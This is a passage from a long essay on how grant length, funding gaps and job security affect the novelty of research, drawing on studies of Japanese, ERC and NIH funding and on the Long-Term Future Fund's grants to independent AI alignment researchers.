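The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 0.6 means that the unusual pairings in a paper's references are about 45% rarer. Senior researchers did more novel work with competitive money, while assistant professors did less. With block funding, assistant professors wrote the most novel papers of all. Women showed a similar pattern to assistant professors, but they led only 5% of the projects, so that result is fragile. Wang and colleagues are confident that junior and senior researchers responded differently to competitive funding, but they did not test whether the drop in novelty among assistant professors alone could be due to chance.

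The pattern has several possible explanations. Reviewers may reject unusual proposals from people they haven't heard of. Juniors may expect this and submit only their safer ideas. Or they may win a grant for a good idea and then stick rigidly to the plan because they need to show that they can deliver. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing projects that went as planned with projects that changed course. They found signs that reviewers were less receptive to juniors' novel ideas and that juniors became more conventional after winning a grant. But they admit that the test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

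Japanese assistant professors are also an odd test of job insecurity, because they rarely risked unemployment until reforms that began around 2000. They had to compete for promotion, but they didn't face an American-style tenure decision. The study compares high- and low-status researchers who mostly had jobs. In one respect this makes it more relevant to grant terms, because it suggests that competing for grants can make junior researchers cautious even when their salaries are safe. A junior researcher on block funding also often worked in a unit led by a full professor, who may have protected her or contributed to the novelty of her papers.

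Since then, Japan has moved further towards competitive funding. *Japanese Science Policies and Their Impacts on Scientific Research*, a 2025 review, argues that this has undermined the country's long-term research. Wang and colleagues' results support this claim for junior researchers but not for senior ones.

The European Research Council (ERC) is evidence against the idea that funders can simply decide to support bold work. The European Union set it up in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research, and the ERC told its panels not to avoid risk. Its grants last five years and average about €2 million. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) exam ​ines about 8,700 applications made between 2007 and 2013. It counts an applicant as having a highly novel record if at least one of their papers from the previous five years was among the 1% most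 novel in its field. To qualify, a paper had to cite two journals that nobody had cited together before, and it scored higher the more distant those journals were.

Applicants with a highly novel record were less likely to win than otherwise similar applicants. Veugelers and colleagues report a larger penalty for early-career applicants, who were up to 12 years past their doctorate, but the difference could easily be chance. Their estimates imply that a highly novel record would lower a 10% chance of winning, which is close to the average, to about 6.8% for an early-career applicant and about 7.3% for an established one. The contrast is sharper among applicants with no highly cited paper, where the penalty was substantial for early-career applicants and statistically unclear for established ones.

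A highly cited paper raised an applicant's chances a lot, but applicants with both highly cited and highly novel papers still did worse than those with highly cited papers and no highly novel ones. Part of the reason may be haste, since each panel had to get through 100 to 200 applications in the first round. Panel members commonly looked up citation counts, although the ERC didn't ask for them, and novel papers take longer to collect citations, many of which come from other fields. This particularly disadvantages young applicants, because their work has had less time to become known. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that the penalty was stronger for applicants outside the top host institutions.

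Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals, so they can't say whether panels rejected risky projects. They show that applicants who had taken risks in the past did worse. For a young researcher, this may be the more worrying result, because it means one unusual paper can make the next grant harder to get.

Veugelers and colleagues also found that, among early-career applicants who reached the final round, winners became slightly more likely to publish highly novel work over the following five years, while losers became much less likely to. Much of the apparent benefit of winning therefore came from the decline among losers. The researchers cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that funders don't reward novelty and were preparing to apply again. They found no such effect among established scientists. However, the early-career effect disappeared when they widened their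 definition to the 5% most novel papers or used a different measure of novelty, so if it is real, it seems limited to the most novel work.

### What happens when a grant lapses

Even a researcher whose grant will be renewed may have to wait for the money. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies how such delays affect the people who work in laboratories. It examines the R01, the NIH's main research grant, which usually lasts four or five years and which biomedical scientists generally need to run their own laboratory. Laboratory heads typically start applying for renewal about a year before the grant expires. In a given year, about 20% of renewal applications succeed.

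Tham and colleagues included only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. In about a fifth of these, more than 30 days passed between the end of the old grant and the start of the new one, and the typical gap among those was nearly three months. Some gaps arose because Congress passed the federal budget late, others because the laboratory had to revise its application. The laboratories with gaps don't seem to have been worse than the others. Among laboratories with a single R01, those with gaps had published more in the years beforehand.

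The economists used tax records to follow about 4,200 people in laboratories with one R01. After a funding gap, they were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Among graduate students and postdocs, the rise was 6 percentage points. About half of the people pushed out of work appear to have left the country, and most published less or stopped publishing. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose laboratories had no gap. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that most of the damage happens in the first few weeks or comes from the uncertainty beforehand. One laboratory head described a technician who had to find another job and had started it by the time the money arrived.

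Funding gaps did not affect professors' employment, which Tham and colleagues attribute to long contracts and university salaries. Their laboratories shrank, however, as people on temporary contracts lost their jobs.

The 13,500 people in laboratories with several R01s were also unaffected, in both employment and pay. Wages are the largest expense in most of these laboratories. When one of several grants lapses, the professor can pay people from another until funding resumes, but a laboratory with one grant has no other grant to draw on. Universities sometimes lend money to cover a gap, but the laboratory heads Tham and colleagues interviewed said the sums were usually too small to keep staff. One said that with a single R01 "you are really exposed to the vagaries of the funding cycle", and all the interviewees tried to win a second grant as a buffer.

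Such buffers have probably become harder to build. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports that the NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s in 2025 than expected.

Funding gaps may indirectly change what people study, though Tham and colleagues didn't measure this. A professor who has lost her most experienced postdoc may be unable to continue a difficult project, and one who fears a gap may spend research time on a second grant application. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* points out that fluctuating grants affect how scientists hire and plan their research agendas. But nobody has shown that having only one grant leads laboratories to choose safer projects.

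### When a grant is a researcher's only income

None of these studies covered people who choose their own research and have no income except a grant, as many independent alignment researchers do. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey earned $157,000 a year on average, and only about $25,000 of it came from grants. The Howard Hughes investigators, the Japanese professors and most ERC applicants also had institutional support. The postdocs and technicians in the laboratories Tham and colleagues studied are the closest match, because they often live on grant money, but they work on someone else's project.

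A researcher with no employer has a job only as long as her grant lasts, which makes it hard to predict how she would respond to a longer one. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants did not make professors without tenure more willing to take risks, and she also has no permanent post. But those professors may have ignored the extra years because their tenure decision came on a fixed date anyway. If so, the result doesn't apply to her, because a longer grant delays her next evaluation, and length could matter more to her than to any of the professors. If they were unwilling because they lacked reputation or savings, length could matter as little to her as it did to them.

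An invented example shows why renewals might matter to a researcher. Suppose she wants three years for an unusual project that will produce no results until the end. With one-year grants, a common length in alignment, she has to win two renewals. If each has a 60% chance of success, she has a 36% chance of reaching the third year. A conventional project with an 80% chance at each renewal would give her a 64% chance. A single three-year grant would fund either project to the end. She would then have a finished project to show when she applied for renewal, although the ERC evidence suggests that a novel record might still count against her.

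The Howard Hughes comparison suggests that short grants might do less harm if researchers knew from the start that the funder would tolerate early failure.

She is probably more exposed to funding gaps than anyone in Tham and colleagues' study. She chooses her research, as a professor does, but has no more protection than a postdoc if the money is late. A month's delay that makes a laboratory lose one technician could end her research agenda, unless she has savings. A second grant would protect her only if it came from a different funder and was up for renewal at a different time. That funder would also need to judge her work differently, since two funders who consult the same few experts are likely to both turn her down.

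## How short grants work for independent alignment researchers

Until recently, an alignment researcher without an employer would often apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Anyone could apply, and the fund considered projects too small for most large funders. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds (2026), the organisation that ran it. Its managers decided to close it in the summer of 2026. Because they published a lot about their decisions, the fund's records show in unusual detail how someone lives on short grants. Many of its overall figures also include grants in other areas, such as biosecurity.

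### From application to payment

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth estimated that each of his grant applications took about a day to write and that a decision usually came in about a month. Before applying, he did most of the work by explaining his ideas publicly until other people could see that he had a plausible plan.

Wentworth also summarised how Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought people won alignment grants. Applicants could show in their application that they understood the problem, which few managed, or have a reference from someone the managers trusted. Otherwise, they needed convincing work online, which Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on.

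The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had other jobs, and in 2023 they generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. Usually only one of them examined an application in detail before the chair checked it. Asya Bergal, who was leaving as chair, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal acknowledged that the fund couldn't reliably answer urgent applications in time.

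An applicant's chances also changed a lot from year to year. The rates in the table include applications that the managers rejected without a full evaluation.

| Period | Accepted | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37% | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19% | 141 | $5.4 million | $38,000 |

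The first row comes from Bergal's figures and the second from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*. The third comes from Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*. All three rates combine first applications with renewals, so they don't show how often existing grantees lost their funding.

A longer version of the 2024 report, *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024), describes the purpose of each public grant. Leaving out degree courses, 57 of the grants for technical AI safety work by individuals state a length:

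| Length | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 8 |
| 4 or 5 months | 17 |
| 6 months | 27 |
| 12 months | 5 |
| More than 12 months | 0 |

A few of these grants are borderline, such as those that combined research with training, but leaving them out would barely change the pattern. The fund often used a six-month grant to let someone try alignment research, and gave more money if it went well. The median six-month grant was $40,000, although some recipients worked part-time and some grants included computing costs.

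Researchers could receive several grants in a row. The fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. It also made at least one longer grant, which provided $100,000 for half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend over two years while another organisation paid the rest. For most researchers, though, even a year of guaranteed income was unusually long.

Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay about 30% less than a person could earn in industry. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs, but not so much that the grants attracted people who hoped to get away with doing little. He also thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. For a researcher who could earn $150,000 in industry, the rule gives $105,000. If that also had to cover the costs of self-employment, it would be worth about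 as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500.

### When the funder is insecure too

The fund's income was unreliable, which made its grantees' funding less secure. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed in late 2022, less money was available, so the fund raised its standards. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new standard. A grantee could therefore do as well as before and still be refused a renewal.

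By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had $993,000 in reserve, about a month of spending at its recent rate. It put on hold roughly 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made, starting with the weakest. In the fund's online discussion of this decision, one person who applied in late April reported waiting about four months without an answer and emailing twice in that time. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

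Standards rose until about September 2023. By the spring of 2024 they had returned to the level of early 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. Someone whose six-month grant ended in September 2023 therefore had to meet a much higher standard for further funding than someone with an identical record whose grant ended the following March. Researchers can't avoid this risk by choosing conventional projects, though those projects may be easier to take to another funder.

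In 2022 about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became Coefficient Giving. A cut at the foundation could therefore have reduced an independent researcher's chances of getting a grant from either one. The fund tried to rely less on the foundation in 2023, during a funding shortage.

### What replaced the fund in 2026

Independent researchers can still get grants, but the funding system is changing. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund explained the closure by saying that other funders had entered the field and that the fund's managers had more valuable things to do with their time. Some of the grants the lead found most exciting were also legally complicated, or risky for the reputation of the charity behind the fund, because they went to individuals instead of organisations, to companies,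 or to work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead had begun to adjust which grants to consider to suit the charity's constraints.

This is rare evidence of a funder becoming more cautious for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. However, it concerns a minority of the fund's grants, and a grant's legal form matters as much as its subject, since even a conventional project can be awkward to fund if the researcher has no employer.

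EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and about $1 million to start with. The fund accepts applications from individuals and expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds wants it to be fast and "tolerant of failure", and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing. EA Funds also argues that the field mainly lacks organisations that can use new money. Someone who wants to work alone on one problem for years is eligible, but may fit the fund's priorities less well than someone who plans to hire a team.

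Up to three quarters of the LTFF's remaining money is going to projects that its former managers choose, mostly through a new platform. The platform lets donors see the same applications and share the cost of those they like, as Oliver Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons*. He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months. Individuals can apply, and no donor can veto another's choice, so an unusual researcher needs to convince only one donor or a trusted adviser.

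The process takes longer than the month Wentworth described. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, with decisions due around 22 October and payment within another month. Someone who applied a day late would get a decision around 22 January 2027 and might be paid in late February, six months after applying. Donors can also use the platform to give selected people a budget for immediate grants. Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will receive part of their money within two weeks.

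Neither announcement sets a standard length for grants to individuals, so more money doesn't necessarily mean more job security. It could if funders used some of it to support the same people for longer.

Other funders have much more money than the LTFF ever did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2026) expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round. The Alignment Project, an international programme led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the project's first round, and 60 initial grantees. These figures suggest that many applicants had institutional backing.

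The number of funders also overstates how many independent sources of money there are. Two of the largest donors in the first Lightcone Commons round are Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the SFF, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. A researcher rejected by one adviser may do better with another, but a change in either donor's plans would affect several funders.

### Why renewal favours quick results

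Suppose two equally able researchers must each apply for more money before their current grants end. One has a conventional project that takes an average of 4 months to produce its first visible result, while the other has an unusual project that takes an average of 18 months. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the waiting time is exponential, meaning that a result is equally likely to arrive in any month if none has arrived yet, the chance of having one by month *t* is

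1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the mean wait. With a 12-month grant and an application six months before the money ends, *t* is 6. The conventional researcher then has something to show 78% of the time, and the unusual one 28% of the time. The table gives the chances for other grants and timetables.

| Length of grant | Applies for renewal | Conventional project | Unusual project |
|---|---|---|---|
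| 6 months | 3 months before the end | 53% | 15% |
| 12 months | 6 months before the end | 78% | 28% |
| 12 months | 3 months before the end | 89% | 39% |
| 12 months | 1 month before the end | 94% | 46% |
| 36 months | 6 months before the end | Nearly 100% | 81% |

The longest wait under the first Lightcone Commons timetable is about six months, and the LTFF's median response time is close to one month. Faster decisions help the unusual project because the researcher can apply later, which gives her more time to get a result first. Even with a one-month wait, she has no result more than half the time. A three-year grant helps much more than a faster decision.

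A missing result hurts a researcher's chance of renewal only if the funder counts it against her. If a funder renews 80% of grantees who have a visible result and 30% of those who don't, then with a 12-month grant and a six-month wait, the conventional researcher has a 69% chance of renewal and the unusual one 44%. With a 36-month grant, the chances are 80% and 71%. A funder who ignored early results would treat them equally at any grant length, but would also find it harder to stop supporting someone who was making no progress.

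The example makes the unusual project look worse than it might be in practice. A good funder can ask about partial progress, and a researcher can publish a sketch of an idea before the main result. But some unusual projects never produce anything that colleagues recognise as a result. The example also doesn't show that unusual research takes longer, and nobody has measured this for alignment.

The LTFF supported Joe Collman's independent work on ways of overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check in November 2019 and September 2020. When he applied again in 2021, the fund manager Adam Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in "debate", a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But Collman had produced little concrete output, and Gleave would normally have expected a record of successful projects after several years of funding.

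The fund gave Collman another $35,000. Gleave explained in Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021* report (2021) that he gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because high-risk research may not produce immediate results. He also intended to give concrete output more weight in any future renewal. The fund thus tolerated early failure to some extent, as Manso's contract for exploration recommends, but it made no promise for the following year. A researcher who read Gleave's comment would have good reason to finish something visible soon.

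Even small renewals could be close decisions. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research.

### Whether small grants let in unusual people

Small grants may also make research more varied. A funder risks little on each one, so it can support people whom no employer would hire, without directing their work. Christiano, an alignment researcher with some money to give away, made an early offer of this kind.

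In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) planned to spend about $120,000 that year on independent researchers, usually at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months. An application could be as short as a paragraph. Christiano expected to fund either topics outside the usual approaches in machine learning or people with unusual backgrounds. He thought detailed oversight often hindered open-ended research.

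This funding was more open than most jobs, but it still depended on one person's judgement. Christiano expected to fund mainly areas he already understood, because they were easiest to assess. In 2017 a project could be unusual by machine learning standards and still be close to his interests.

Grantees could also renew their funding based on their results. After the grant, Christiano would estimate in hindsight how much he would have paid for the work, and the grantee could sell him up to half of the credit for it. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months, and he values her work at $300,000. She sells him 30% of the credit and gets $90,000 for the next six months. To get another $60,000, she would have needed him to value her work at $120,000 or more. Someone with a good idea but no results yet would have gained little from this option.

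The LTFF went further and funded agendas its managers didn't share or understand. Habryka recommended a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner to work for a year, although he strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially worthwhile to reward work that proved him partly wrong. In Kosoy's case, Habryka relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions, because he had engaged relatively little with the learning-theoretic agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply.

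Kosoy's grant is probably the clearest example of the fund supporting idiosyncratic research, but she already had good references and another organisation paying half of her stipend. An unknown person with an equally difficult theory would have had a much harder time convincing anyone.

The fund's voting practice also favoured grants that one manager was very enthusiastic about, even when the others were more neutral. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that strong individual enthusiasm was more likely than general approval to identify a great success. The fund also raised its standards for mechanistic interpretability, which was increasingly well funded, partly to encourage research on other agendas. These policies conflict with the idea that dependence on a funder always pushes people towards popular topics.

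But the grants themselves were less unusual than the policies might suggest. Of the 57 technical grants with a stated length, roughly a third mention interpretability. About a quarter extended or followed projects that newcomers had begun with mentors at MATS. Many recipients had no employer but still had a mentor and a recognised agenda. The fund didn't publish a comparable list of rejections, so it's unclear whether it turned away applicants with more unusual ideas or simply received more applications on popular subjects.

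Light oversight let grantees change direction. The stated purpose of one of Logan Smith's grants was to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, but Smith's team then published results on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns in a model's internal activity. Smith was able to pursue this method before it became popular. Anthropic later published similar work that attracted a lot of attention. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, considered this line of research one of the most meaningful advances of 2023, but a senior researcher told the fund that Anthropic's version was much more valuable than the independent work.

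Some new funders explicitly require unusual ideas. *Find funding fast* (2026) describes a programme of $10,000 grants for ideas that others might hesitate to support. Its first ten grants went mainly to technical AI safety work. At the Long-Term Future Fund's median rate of $40,000 for six months, $10,000 lasts about six weeks. That may be enough to test a strange idea, but it won't support someone through several years of developing one. Part-time grantmakers may be another source of funding, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends giving them money to distribute alongside specialist organisations.

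Short grants therefore seem better at helping unusual people start than at keeping them going. The exceptions, such as Kosoy and Wentworth, had built reputations that made later grants easier to win.

### Who can afford to keep applying

Wentworth's 2021 account of life on grants is cheerful. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose his own research agenda. He described this independence as self-employment "and everything that goes with it", including having to work out what was worth doing. He thought this freedom was a big advantage for the people he was addressing.

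He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019, after a year of trying different things. He thought someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field might need only a few months, but they would still have to support themselves during that time.

Wentworth's later grants show that success didn't necessarily bring a long contract. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report (2021) recommended that a private donor give $50,000 for a year of his research. In January 2024 the fund gave him $200,000, also for one year. A larger stipend does make it easier to build up savings, though.

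By contrast, Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Christiano paid him $5,000 a month for nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to the LTFF and another fund, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely, and for family reasons he didn't want to move.

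Möhn blamed himself more than the system. He thought he had tried to produce results before learning enough mathematics and machine learning, and had moved between areas instead of building up experience in one. He had also wasted time and made too few contacts who could vouch for him. A longer grant might have let him fill these gaps, or it might have paid for more work that never became good enough.

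Möhn left the field partly for lack of money, but he is not an example of someone who suffered for an unusual agenda. His last project was on amplification, a method of combining AI systems into a more capable one, and one of the topics Christiano had listed. In a later note, Möhn wondered whether he should have chosen programming-language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. If so, trying to be useful had made his work less distinctive before any funder judged it.

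People with families face a harder choice. In an online discussion in 2023, a married parent of two said that grants of six to twelve months were far too insecure for their situation. In another discussion, from about 2022, someone asked whether a mid-career person who wanted to raise a family could live on such grants. One American grantee answered that it had worked so far. This person had kept their old job until a one-year grant was certain, and had won each renewal well before the previous grant ran out. They paid for their own health and disability insurance.

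The American grantee argued that winning one grant was good evidence that a researcher could win the next. Another participant thought a first grant was weaker evidence than that, because funders sometimes pay for a trial they expect to fail. If a newcomer has a 20% chance of being outstanding, a six-month trial can be a good bet for the funder but a much worse one for a newcomer who has to give up a permanent job to take it.

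Taking a grant doesn't always mean giving up a job. In 2021 the LTFF gave Aryeh Englander $100,000 to make up for lost income while he worked half-time at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and studied for a doctorate in AI. Because he kept his job, losing the grant would not have left him without any income. But this arrangement requires the employer's agreement, and a doctorate is a more conventional choice than an independent agenda.

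These accounts suggest that short grants may change what researchers work on, by rewarding projects that produce something before the next application, and that they also affect who can afford to remain a researcher. Gleave's warning to Collman is some evidence that short grants influence the choice of project, but none of these accounts shows anyone dropping an unusual idea to win a renewal. The evidence that they affect who can stay is stronger, although it comes from a few people who chose to describe their own experience.

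Short grants could make independent researchers look bolder as a group even if insecurity makes each of them more cautious. If people with children or little savings leave, those who remain will more often be young, wealthy or unusually willing to take risks.

The options open to researchers who leave also matter. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had paid to study sparse autoencoders, and that they continued their interpretability work there. If so, they could move from short grants to a salary because a company wanted their work. A researcher whose agenda interests no company may have to give it up to get the same security.

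## Whether secure or independent alignment researchers do more unconventional work

No study appears to have measured whether alignment researchers who have secure jobs or work independently choose more unusual agendas than others in the field. The closest studies compare what different kinds of institutions publish.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback and 24% on mechanistic interpretability. None were about control or the risks of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have most reason to do safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. They also note that companies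 leave some of their research unpublished.

According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), from January 2020 to March 2025, 20% of companies' papers on generative AI were about safety and reliability, compared with 14% of universities' papers. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing.

These studies show what institutions publish, which depends on much more than job security. They can't distinguish a tenured professor from her doctoral students, or a company researcher with ten years' savings from one who started last month.

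### Who leads the small agendas and the crowded ones

Arb Research's review of the year to November 2025 allows a rough comparison. An agenda counts as small here if Arb's highest estimate of its workforce is ten full-time equivalents or fewer, and as crowded if the lowest estimate is at least 100. Eighteen agendas are small and five are crowded. The table gives examples, with the latest known position of one or two researchers Arb names for each.

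| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Researchers and positions | Funders Arb lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Vanessa Kosoy, grant-funded | Two charitable funders, two British government bodies |
| Brain-like AI safety (how human social instincts work, and whether AI could have something similar) | 1–5 | Steven Byrnes, nonprofit employee | Astera Institute |
| Tiling agents (AI systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves) | 1–10 | Abram Demski, grant-funded | None |
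| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts) | 1–10 | John Wentworth, grant-funded in 2024 | None |
| Heuristic explanations (mathematical predictions of when a network will behave badly) | 1–10 | Jacob Hilton, head of a nonprofit | None |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals) | 1–10 | Yoshua Bengio, professor and nonprofit founder | Six, mostly charitable |
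| Iterative alignment | Over 500 | Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind; Jacob Steinhardt, professor | Most of the industry |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | Chris Olah, Anthropic; David Bau, professor | None |
| Capability tests | Over 100 | Beth Barnes, head of a nonprofit; Mary Phuong, Google DeepMind | Companies, charities, governments |

Of the six people in the table with small agendas, only Bengio has a permanent academic post. Three have lived on grants and two work for nonprofits, so most of the six are less secure than a tenured professor, but none works for a company that sells AI products. Arb also lists AI companies as funders of only six of the 18 small agendas, compared with four of the five crowded ones.

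The rule has serious weaknesses. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and the same person can appear under several agendas. Soon after publication, a reader complained that three titles listed for AE Studio didn't exist. The researchers in the table are well known, so they may be more secure than others who share their agendas.

The counts also depend on how finely Arb divides the field. Tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda all belong to the theory of what agents are and how they think. Combined, they would form one agenda of up to 23 people, which wouldn't count as small.

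An agenda can also stop being unusual quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024. By late 2025, Arb listed all three companies among the groups working on it, alongside the nonprofit Redwood Research. Someone who chose control in 2023 took a much bigger risk than someone who chose it two years later, but the rule would classify them the same way.

### Whether the agenda or the security came first

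If security makes people bolder, some researchers should take up unusual agendas after they become secure. Several of the best-known independent researchers took up theirs before they were secure.

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Steven Byrnes writes that he has had the same main concern since he was "hobby-blogging" about AI safety in 2019. He expects someone to work out, or reinvent, the brain's main learning algorithm, which he believes is more powerful than language models. So he held this unusual view before anyone paid him to pursue it. The introduction to his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* describes him as a former physicist who is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute.

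Byrnes's job may still have affected what he did next. In 2024 he mostly worked on neuroscience, which he finds easier and more immediately satisfying than applying it to alignment. In 2025 he turned to the harder task, and *My AGI safety research* compares that year to wading through waist-deep mud. Byrnes doesn't credit his job for the decision, but a researcher who had to apply for money every six months would have had good reason to stay with neuroscience.

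Vanessa Kosoy published the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, so in her case too the agenda came before her two-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. She now has several funders. Wentworth left a job in data science and developed his theory of abstraction while living on grants of a year or less. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, were already working on Demski's subject in about 2013. In *Understanding trust project update*, Demski reports that he received funding in 2025 for that year and the next, and that he has enough money to continue for longer. This money helps him pursue an old interest but doesn't explain how he came to have it.

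tsvibt's decade of work ended differently. tsvibt now thinks that alignment is so hard that increasing human intelligence would be a better investment. Here the difficulty of the problem seems to have mattered at least as much as the shortage of posts.

Established academics give the claim more support. Stuart Russell had been a professor at Berkeley for about 30 years when he founded its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. Most academics dismissed alignment at the time. Yoshua Bengio had been a professor in Montreal since the 1990s and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, before he turned to the dangers of AI in 2023. He later founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI.

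Both men had job security long before they had the agenda. Their fame, which attracts donors and students, gave them far more protection than tenure alone provides. Bengio had tenure for decades before he changed direction, and he did so because his view of how fast AI was advancing changed in 2023. His security may have made the move easier, but it didn't prompt it. Thousands of other tenured computer scientists stayed with their old subjects.

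Some tenured outsiders have brought their own tools to alignment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs. They are using the economics of incentives and information to study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and what it should be built to remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that Silverstein developed with a colleague. The method should make it easier to predict what a model will learn. Arb's small agendas include papers by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

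These projects are unusual for alignment research but fairly ordinary for the people doing them. Bergemann and Morris have studied the design of information for years. If alignment researchers ignore their results, other economists can still read and cite them. Tenured outsiders may therefore make the field more varied without taking much personal risk. An alignment researcher who wanted to use information economics would have to learn it first, and the resulting work might impress neither economists nor other alignment researchers.

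People who have worked in more than one kind of position make a better comparison, because their abilities and tastes stay roughly the same. Richard Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in late 2024. He then published "Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency", which Arb places in an agenda with 5 to 10 people. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side. While there, he helped build WebGPT, a web-browsing model that became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, whose theoretical agenda is also small.

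Ngo and Hilton both did their most unusual work after leaving well-paid jobs. Their savings may have made that work possible, but they may also have left because their interests had already changed.

Alex Turner moved the other way, joining Google DeepMind after a year's stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund. Arb names him in a small agenda on whether stories about badly behaved AI in training data make AI systems behave badly. So joining a large company didn't restrict him to crowded agendas.

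Other secure people have chosen mainstream work. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, favours repeated experiments. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also has a role at OpenAI, works on making models forget dangerous knowledge, as part of a field of 10 to 50 people. At least 500 people work on iterative alignment, and many of them presumably earn enough to save several years' living costs.

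These cases show that job security isn't enough to make a researcher unconventional. But they don't rule out an effect, because researchers who believe in the accepted agendas have no unusual ideas that they would drop for fear of losing their jobs.

### Conviction and the people nobody sees

Perhaps researchers with unconventional ideas choose independence. A researcher who finds the accepted agendas convincing can earn much more at a company, so she has little reason to live on grants, while one who finds them hopeless may have no other option. Independent researchers would then look unconventional as a group even if independence had changed none of them. Byrnes, Kosoy and Demski fit this explanation well, because all three kept the same interests while their funding changed.

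Their persistence also suggests that conviction matters more than security. However, a search for unusual researchers finds only those who carried on, so Arb's review leaves out people who had a strange idea, couldn't afford to pursue it and took a normal job.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 100 researchers with unusual ideas. Twenty would pursue them whatever happened, and 80 would do so only in a secure job. If one in ten of each group gets a secure job, the numbers are:

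| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue their idea | 10 | 18 |
| Give it up | 0 | 72 |

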